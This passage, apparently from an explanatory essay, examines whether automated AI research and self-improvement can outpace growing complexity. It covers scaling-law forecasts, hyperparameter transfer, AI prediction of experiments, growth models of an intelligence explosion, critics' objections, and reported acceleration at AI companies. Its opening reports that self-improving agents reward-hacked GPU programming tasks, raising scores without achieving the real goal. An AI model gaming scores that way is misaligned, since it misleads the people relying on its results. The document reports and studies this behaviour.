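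Results on four other benchmarks are more convincing. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all of them, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any used in the search. It was also less prone to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving the real goal. On a set of GPU programming tasks, the rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

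Much of the redesign dealt with how the agent spends its budget. The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and included its full history in every prompt. The last one switches between five strategies and reads a short summary instead of the full history. The summary made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. When cost limited a run, the savings paid for more attempts.

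The agent's code also became more complicated. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts improve performance and which are unused leftovers from earlier steps. One rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but the researchers found that it never changed the agent's choice in the benchmark runs. The loop had kept it because the version containing it scored well overall. Leftovers like this make the agent harder to understand and to fit into a working product.

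The human-built agent made every rewrite in the main run, so that run did not test whether the agent became better at making improvements. The researchers tested this separately by giving the outer role to an agent from the middle of the run. In three runs of 50 steps, it raised the inner agent's grade to an average of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent in the same role. With the evolved agent, the grade came close to its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but results varied so much between runs that the researchers consider the comparison inconclusive.

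These results are compatible with those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Replacing an agent may make the next improvements easier if the original was very simple, but make little difference if engineers had refined it for two years. Both systems kept the underlying language models fixed, so the results don't show what happens when agents improve the model that writes the changes.

A high score on research tasks may also be a poor guide to how well an agent improves other agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this by judging an agent on its whole line of descendants. This requires more testing. Grading an agent on research takes one round of tasks, but grading its ability to improve others takes a round for every rewrite it proposes. Weco's comparison took about 300 steps and was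 inconclusive, and Srikanth and colleagues say that a decisive one would cost too much.

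## Predicting a change's effect before making it

Developers cannot afford to test every idea on a full-size model, but they need fewer trials if they can predict a change's effect. They do this mainly by measuring the effect in small models and extrapolating.

### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Developers first train several small models with the same recipe and different amounts of computation. They then fit a scaling law to the final losses, such as

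L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here C is the compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that remains however much compute developers use. Developers can therefore use the formula that describes diminishing returns to forecast the loss.

Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute reach losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. If that ratio holds, the next two tenfold increases will lower it by 0.256 and 0.205, so a run with 10,000 units should reach about 2.32. The fitted formula is L = 1.5 + 2C^(−0.097), where L is the loss and C is the compute.

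Small errors in the measured losses grow in the forecast. If chance had raised the third loss to 2.79, the forecast would have been 2.36, an error more than four times as large as the error in that loss. More pilot runs reduce this problem, but *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the exponent still makes the forecast less certain the further it extrapolates from the pilot runs. In a simulation from *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals contained the losses of larger runs only 61% of the time.

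OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any results from that run, and the prediction closely matched the final loss.

OpenAI published that forecast only after the run had finished. Marin, an open research project, has since registered forecasts in advance. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes one for a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens of text. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Liang's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, and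 that the finished run achieved a lower loss.

Researchers can also forecast the effects of some changes to the training recipe. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports predictions for new mixtures of training data in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%.

These errors are larger than they look because loss changes slowly with compute. In the example above, lowering the final loss by 0.2% takes about 6% more compute, and lowering it by 1% takes about a third more. *DataDecide* (2025) adds that a small forecast error does not show whether a forecast would pick the better of two datasets, since developers usually train a large model only on the one they chose.

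### Carrying settings across sizes

A forecast assumes that the large model will train as well as the small ones did. That depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The best learning rate for a narrow network is often much too high for a wide one.

Each neuron adds up signals from all the neurons in the layer before it. With random starting weights, these signals partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √d, where d is the layer's width. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes reinforce one another and grow as d. With a method such as Adam, where each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, a layer 16 times as wide changes its output about 16 times as much per step.

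The maximal update parametrisation, which Greg Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for this. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that it divides the learning rate of these layers by their width and sets the scale of the starting weights. If 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. A network a tenth as wide has about a hundredth as many parameters, so developers can try 100 settings on it with roughly the compute needed for one run of the large network on the same text.

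The original rule covers only width. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings carry over to longer training only with a further correction. Marin multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For 600 billion tokens, this reduces the learning rate to about a fifth. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust the penalty on large weights.

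A new design may need a new scaling rule. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 models used grouped-query attention, in which several parts of an attention layer share some of their computation. Chickering, Wang and colleagues derived the scaling rule for it in *GQA-μP* (2026), and they believe they were the first to do so.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that changing the learning rate of just the embedding layer, which converts tokens into lists of numbers, made settings transfer almost as well in a standard network as under the full rule. Most of the coupling between width and learning rate may therefore come from that layer.

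### Changes that do not carry over

Many improvements disappear when researchers try them in a new setting. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase, using a model with about 220 million parameters. Most did not improve performance. The paper suggests that many changes help only in the setting where their inventors tested them, or rely on details that other implementations lack.

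Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes (the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified model). They trained each version with 1.2 billion parameters and tested it on 12 tasks. Six changes seemed to help, six seemed to do harm, and seven made no detectable difference. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found only two statistically significant improvements, of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points.

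Training with one of the two, HybridNorm, then broke down at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, at about the same point each time. The nine changes that trained successfully at the larger size each helped or hurt as they had in the small tests, but the order of the most promising ones changed. The small tests were therefore better at predicting whether a change would help than which change would help most.

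All versions used the same training settings, so some changes may have failed only because they needed different settings. That would be another case of coupling. A developer who tests a change alone can reject a good idea because the rest of the recipe does not suit it.

A small test can also hide a large benefit. Suppose design A follows the earlier formula, so its loss above the floor of 1.5 starts at 2.0 and falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in compute. Design B starts at 2.2 but falls by 25%:

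| Compute | Design A, loss above the floor | Design B, loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

A team that compared the designs only at 1 or 10 units would choose A. At 10,000 units, A would need more than five times as much compute to match B. The team could foresee this by fitting a curve to each design, but that would require training every candidate at several sizes.

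*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) argues that much of the field's progress has been of this kind. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested important changes from that period on small networks, those changes accounted for less than a 10-fold gain.

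They attribute most of the rest to changes whose benefit grows with compute. The LSTM, an older kind of network that the transformer largely replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimate that the switch to transformers and a better division of compute between parameters and data account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. However, they extrapolated this figure from networks with at most 29 million parameters, so it depends on the same kind of long-range forecast that their results show to be risky.

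One forecast that went wrong was about how to divide compute. The 2020 scaling law of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues allocated less of any extra compute to data than the 2022 law of Hoffmann and colleagues did. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research that traces such discrepancies to the use of small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the newer law made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute.

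If good ideas help only at large scale, limited compute makes them harder to discover as well as to use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's abilities only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Automated research could then produce much better algorithms with little immediate effect on the AI's abilities.

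### Why abilities are harder to forecast than loss

Loss averages over many words, so it changes smoothly, but a test score can stay flat and then jump. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to the right answer on a multiple-choice question. It chooses that answer if the most likely wrong answer has 35%, but not if a wrong answer has 45%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability assigned to wrong answers as the reason such scores are hard to predict.

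Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, therefore predict accuracy in two steps. They first predict a smooth measure of task performance from model size and the amount of training data, then convert that measure into accuracy. Marin does something similar, because its smaller models score near chance even while the probability they give to correct answers is rising. Apple's *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that, in tests on models with up to 17 billion parameters, predicting accuracy directly works better because errors in the two steps compound.

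A change can also alter the relationship between loss and ability. In experiments by Zhao, Lu and colleagues, two changes each lowered average accuracy by about 6 points, but one raised the loss by 3% and the other by 13%. A third raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points.

Training after pretraining weakens the relationship further. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect later reinforcement learning. According to figures from Anthropic in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability.

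### How well people and AI models predict experiments

Many ideas have no scaling law to predict their effect, so developers have to judge them by experience. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can make such judgements. Three models proposed changes to solutions for eight machine-learning competitions. For each change, five models then predicted the new score from the current code, its score and the proposed change.

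The best language model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of 82% of the changes' effects. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, so they shared about half their variation with the actual results. Under a simple statistical model, the idea it rated highest among many would bring, on average, about 70% of the gain of the best idea. But it underestimated large effects, typically predicting 1.2 units when the actual effect was 2. Its R² also varied by task, from 0.94 on one to 0.39 on another.

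The test may have been easier than real research. In half of the cases, the researchers asked for changes that would worsen the score, while a developer has to choose among ideas that all look like improvements.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested predictions on 1,173 experiments from longer research projects, measuring each error relative to the usual change in score between experiments in the same project. Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation between identical experiments made an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' error was about halfway between these two values.

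Jaffe and Sherburn compared how well human experts and models choose experiments, but did not ask the experts for predictions. The experts and models described experiments to the same coding agent, which ran them. The best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Good predictions probably contributed to the model's advantage, though choosing experiments also involves interpreting earlier results. The experts were better at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest of them began by measuring how much repeated runs varied and ignored gains smaller than that, while one of the leading models rarely repeated a run.

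In the natural sciences, human experts have also been better than AI models at judging which results they can predict. *SciPredict* (2026) found that experts predicted about 20% of experimental results correctly, compared with 14% to 26% for the models. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. A researcher who knows which predictions to trust can skip the experiments those predictions cover and run the others.

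Developers can also start a run and predict the rest of it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed AI models the first fifth of each of 682 training runs. The best model did only slightly better than a curve-fitting program given no information about the experiment on smooth loss curves, but much better on noisy reinforcement learning curves. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

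Knowing what the change was helped prediction in another of their tests. Pairs of runs differed in a piece of code that took effect only after the visible part of the curve. Two AI models given a description of the code correctly predicted the better run in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead in the visible part was right 46% of the time.

Records of related experiments also improve predictions. They reduced the error in predicting loss curves by 39% in the same study, and *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that they improved the ranking of proposed changes in all five research settings it tested. Each trial can therefore improve later predictions, as long as the changes are similar.

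### What a prediction is worth

Suppose one idea in ten helps, and a predictor correctly judges 80% of the helpful ideas and 80% of the others. Out of 100 ideas, it approves 8 of the 10 helpful ones and 18 of the 90 others. A team that tests only the approved ideas needs 3.25 trials per improvement instead of 10. This saves $675 per improvement if a trial costs $100, and about $38 million if a trial costs $5.6 million, as DeepSeek-V3's training did.

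If only one idea in 1,000 helps, the same predictor cuts the number of trials per improvement from 1,000 to about 250. It can never reduce that number by more than a factor of four, because it wrongly predicts that a fifth of the useless ideas will help. If complexity makes helpful changes rarer, a predictor with fixed accuracy lowers the number of trials needed per improvement but does not stop that number from rising.

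Predictions about single changes can also fail when developers combine the changes. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate effects gave 21.7. They measured this in small networks, where such tests take little compute. If each test takes a hundredth of the compute of a full run, testing all 190 pairs of 20 candidate changes takes about as much compute as two full runs. Testing every possible combination takes about as much as 10,000 full runs.

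Small tests cannot reveal an interaction that appears only at a larger size, however many combinations they cover. HybridNorm's instability, for example, appeared only in the larger, more expensive trial.

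## Whether foresight grows as fast as complexity

A predictor with fixed accuracy also falls behind when each change affects more parts. Suppose a change affects k coupled parts, and a developer predicts each effect correctly with probability p. If the predictions are independent and the change works only when all of them are right, it works with probability

p^k.

At p = 0.95, that is 60% for 10 parts and 0.6% for 100. To get back to 60% with 100 parts, the developer needs p = 0.995. With ten times as many parts, the error rate has to be a tenth as large.

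### How accurate predictions need to be

Modules reduce k. If the 100 parts form ten modules of ten and a change stays inside one module, its chance of working is 60% again. If the change also has to respect two interfaces, the chance is 54%. When a change has to alter every module, a developer who can test the modules separately can finish them one at a time, in about 17 module-sized attempts on average. A developer who can test only the whole system needs an average of 169 attempts, each ten times as large.

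Quick tests make up for poor predictions. A developer with p = 0.95 mispredicts 5% of effects. If tests catch 90% of those mistakes early enough to fix them, only 0.5% of effects go wrong, the same as for a developer with p = 0.995 and no tests. Bun's port to Rust benefited from tests like these. Testing helps much less when the first realistic test is a full training run.

The formula is too strict when a mistake only reduces the benefit of a change. Suppose a change gains 1 unit, and each side effect unpredictably adds or subtracts about 0.05. With 100 side effects, their combined effect is typically about 0.5 in either direction, and the change helps about 98% of the time. With 10,000, it is typically about 5, and the change helps about 58% of the time. Complexity still makes prediction harder, but more slowly than the formula implies, because the combined effect of the side effects grows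 only as the square root of their number.

Measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, give some evidence of how fast AI's error rate is falling. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that a constant chance of failure per unit of task time would explain why models fail more often on longer tasks. On that assumption, the p^k formula applies with time in place of parts, and the error rate halves each time the horizon doubles. By METR's figures, the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. The number of coupled parts would have to grow faster than that for the models' chance of success to fall.

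The comparison is rough, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. A 50% success rate is also a low standard. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute of a task, a model with a ten-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes. Tracing faults through a large system also remains difficult. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

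### When progress speeds up

Even an AI that keeps up with complexity may need more research for each improvement than for the last. In 2013, Yudkowsky compared the problem to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average and grows if it causes more than one. In the first artificial chain reaction, in 1942, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the small share of neutrons that uranium releases after a delay. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average. Growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it produces. For AI, a round may include a training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more.

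Yudkowsky described three positions on the return. In the "fizzle", each equal gain takes exponentially more work, so the gain from work w is about log w. A million units of work yield a gain of about 13.8, and reinvesting that gain as extra work still leaves the total gain at about 13.8. In the "combustion", AI gradually speeds up an economy that has long grown roughly exponentially, and no single AI contributes much of the growth. In the "explosion", AI grows much faster than human science because it can also improve the mind that makes the discoveries, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2008. He defended this last position but presented the size of the return as an open problem.

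Economists have a standard growth law for this. Let A be the level of AI technology and R the amount of research effort. Then

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to added research effort, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, δR^λA^(−β). If AI does all the research and the amount it does rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to

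A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before. Under the law, A would then double infinitely many times within about 15 times the duration of the first doubling, so the law must break down before then. If β is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers had doubled only about four times while density doubled about 21 times, so r, the number of density doublings per doubling of researchers, was about 5. For the US economy as a whole, their figures imply an r of about one third. Ideas became harder to find in both cases,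 but if research effort grew in step with its results, only the economy-wide figure would rule out acceleration.

For AI software, Tadepalli compares a new estimate of r with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025):

| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
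| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so it is unclear from the data whether progress would speed up. But Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years.

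Tadepalli's model allows for partial automation. It separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Greater efficiency alone is limited by the tasks that still need people. If every task is essential and people must do a tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, even when all the researchers move to that tenth. Greater capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks. Acceleration therefore requires a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

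The central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs over the range of published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, the input for which existing estimates differ most. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

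### Whether compute limits research

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which may be the main obstacle. Suppose labour and compute matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product. If AI multiplies labour by ten and compute stays fixed, output grows by a factor of only 3.2. In the growth law, fixing compute halves λ and therefore r. If the estimates in the table describe labour and compute growing together, halving those estimates brings every central value below 1.

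Researchers disagree about how well labour can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find in their main analysis that the two are strong substitutes, so extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. But they caution that compute may still limit progress if progress depends on experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Their data on research compute and wages are limited.

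The size of a useful experiment matters because better algorithms reduce the compute a given experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a fixed ability. But if a useful experiment always needs a tenth of the compute of the largest run, a company with fixed hardware can run no more of them than before. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little about the largest models from small experiments, but they can already extrapolate from very small runs and may get better at it. Better foresight would therefore reduce both the compute needed and the number of failed attempts.

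### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence depends on its surroundings. No human brain has designed a greater intelligence on its own, and people solve hard problems largely with the tools and knowledge of their civilisation. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries produce better instruments and methods. Yet he judged that scientific progress has been roughly linear while the resources put into science have grown exponentially, because bottlenecks and diminishing returns offset the gains.

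Yudkowsky replied that year that the human brain does far better than other primate brains in a wide range of surroundings, even on the Moon, for which evolution never prepared it. Differences between minds therefore matter a great deal, even if every mind needs tools. The growth law also suggests an answer about science, where the number of scientists has not grown in proportion to their discoveries because a discovery does not create more scientists the way a more efficient AI can create more copies of itself. The historical record shows strong diminishing returns, but not what happens when the workforce grows with its own results. Chollet's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because copies of an AI still share the same chips and wait for the same experiments.

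In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued more broadly that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters need strong evidence for it. Thorstad also argued that ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow progress, and physical limits eventually stop hardware growth. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

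Whether a gain is linear depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one, and a program that gains 400 points every few years multiplies those odds by ten each time. Time horizons, measured in hours, have grown exponentially, but compute has also grown rapidly, and Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software. Progress could speed up for a while before physical limits stop it, and ten doublings would already make AI about a thousand times more efficient. Thorstad's other points concern the size of r and of the bottlenecks, and the estimates so far are too uncertain to confirm or refute them.

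### Whether an AI can understand itself

In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel asked in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* how we know that any level of intelligence can handle its own complexity, given that many people cannot handle that of a worm's brain. This resembles Allen's complexity brake, except that the system under study grows along with the one studying it. Kruel accepted that intelligence has advantages over evolution, such as thinking ahead, jumping fitness gaps and copying others' solutions. But he argued that intelligence and evolution both depend on luck for real novelty, and that the gaps between discoveries may widen faster than intelligence gets better at crossing them.

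Making more attempts can partly make up for relying on luck, if each attempt is quick to check. Kruel asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did so by playing against itself, and every game had a clear result. Attempts to invent a training method are harder to check, and the poor results on InnovationEval are closer to what Kruel expected.

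A commenter on the essay suggested that self-improvement might quickly run into diminishing returns, because designing circuits and managing memory involve problems that nobody knows how to solve both exactly and efficiently. The commenter acknowledged that the cases that arise in practice may be much easier than the worst ones. Another commenter replied that a system could keep improving by solving many easier problems.

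A stronger claim, that no system can fully model itself, is partly true. A machine with N bits of memory cannot hold a complete record of its current state and still have room to compute anything from it. Predicting behaviour is harder still. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can correctly predict what every program will do, because someone could write a program that consults the prediction and does the opposite.

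Neither result rules out self-improvement. A program can contain a full copy of its own source code, and an AI can keep its weights on a disk and read them in pieces. It can also change a copy of itself and test the changed version. Turing's result excludes only a method that works for every program, whereas a developer needs to know whether one particular change helps. Gradient descent requires even less knowledge, since it improves billions of parameters using one slope for each, without a description of what any of them does.

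Improvement therefore needs only partial models, but these can miss interactions between parts. Suppose an AI studies its own trillion parameters in pieces of a million. It needs a million readings to cover every piece, but about 500 billion comparisons to check every pair of pieces for interactions. If each piece interacts with only ten others, and the AI knows which ones, it needs at most 10 million comparisons. The usefulness of partial models therefore depends on how modular the system is.

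### AI that explains neurons

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could explain neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. They showed GPT-4 passages of text along with a neuron's activations and asked it to describe what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only this description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The closer the predictions came to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored.

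Just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, partly because a short description cannot capture a neuron that serves many features. The method also worked poorly on larger models. At least in this test, understanding fell behind as the system grew, even though the explaining model was far more capable than the one it explained.

Later methods look for features instead of neurons and trace how one affects another. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such a method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features representing Texas as an internal step. When they replaced these with the features for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The researchers had predicted what an internal change would do, which is the kind of foresight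 a designer needs. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation.

Progress in AI has not required a detailed understanding of models' internals. Developers have made models much more capable by relying mainly on gradients, tests and forecasts from small runs.

Automating AI development could make it easier or harder for people to follow. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to check than a person's. But researchers who no longer write the code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors, and the results may become harder to understand. If so, human foresight could shrink as the systems grow, and development would depend more on AI's foresight.

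### The pace inside AI companies

If AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty, progress should speed up at the companies that use AI most. Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) stated that the company's AI research had not significantly accelerated end to end, and that people remained involved even as AI took over some of the work. Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

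However, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement was contributing a great deal to the company's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

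Both statements could be true. AI could do a growing share of the work while each improvement takes more work than the last, which would leave the overall pace unchanged. Things may also have changed between the two statements. The article also links AI's help to a faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

The evidence for acceleration is stronger at Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's index of overall ability, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including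 other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where easy testing reduces the need for foresight.

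Doubling the pace of AI progress may require research labour to speed up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that because training compute also drives progress, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

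If Cotra's figure is right, compute limits and the increasing difficulty of new ideas offset most of AI's contribution. But the figure follows mainly from its assumptions, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as showing no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. Both views can be right if AI labour grows fast enough to supply the increasing effort each improvement takes. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. One year of faster progress is too short to show how long such growth can last.

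METR's assessment quickly changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even the member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of AI reaching that point before 2029. By November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the members expected AI to reach it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

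Much of the revision doesn't depend on progress speeding up further. The group found that progress would probably reach this point by the end of 2027 if it continued at its recent rate. But the forecasts rely on METR's estimate more than on any other source, so they don't independently support it. The pace is also hard to predict. Less than three months earlier, in its most aggressive forecast, the group had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much by November as METR's figures imply at less than 4%.
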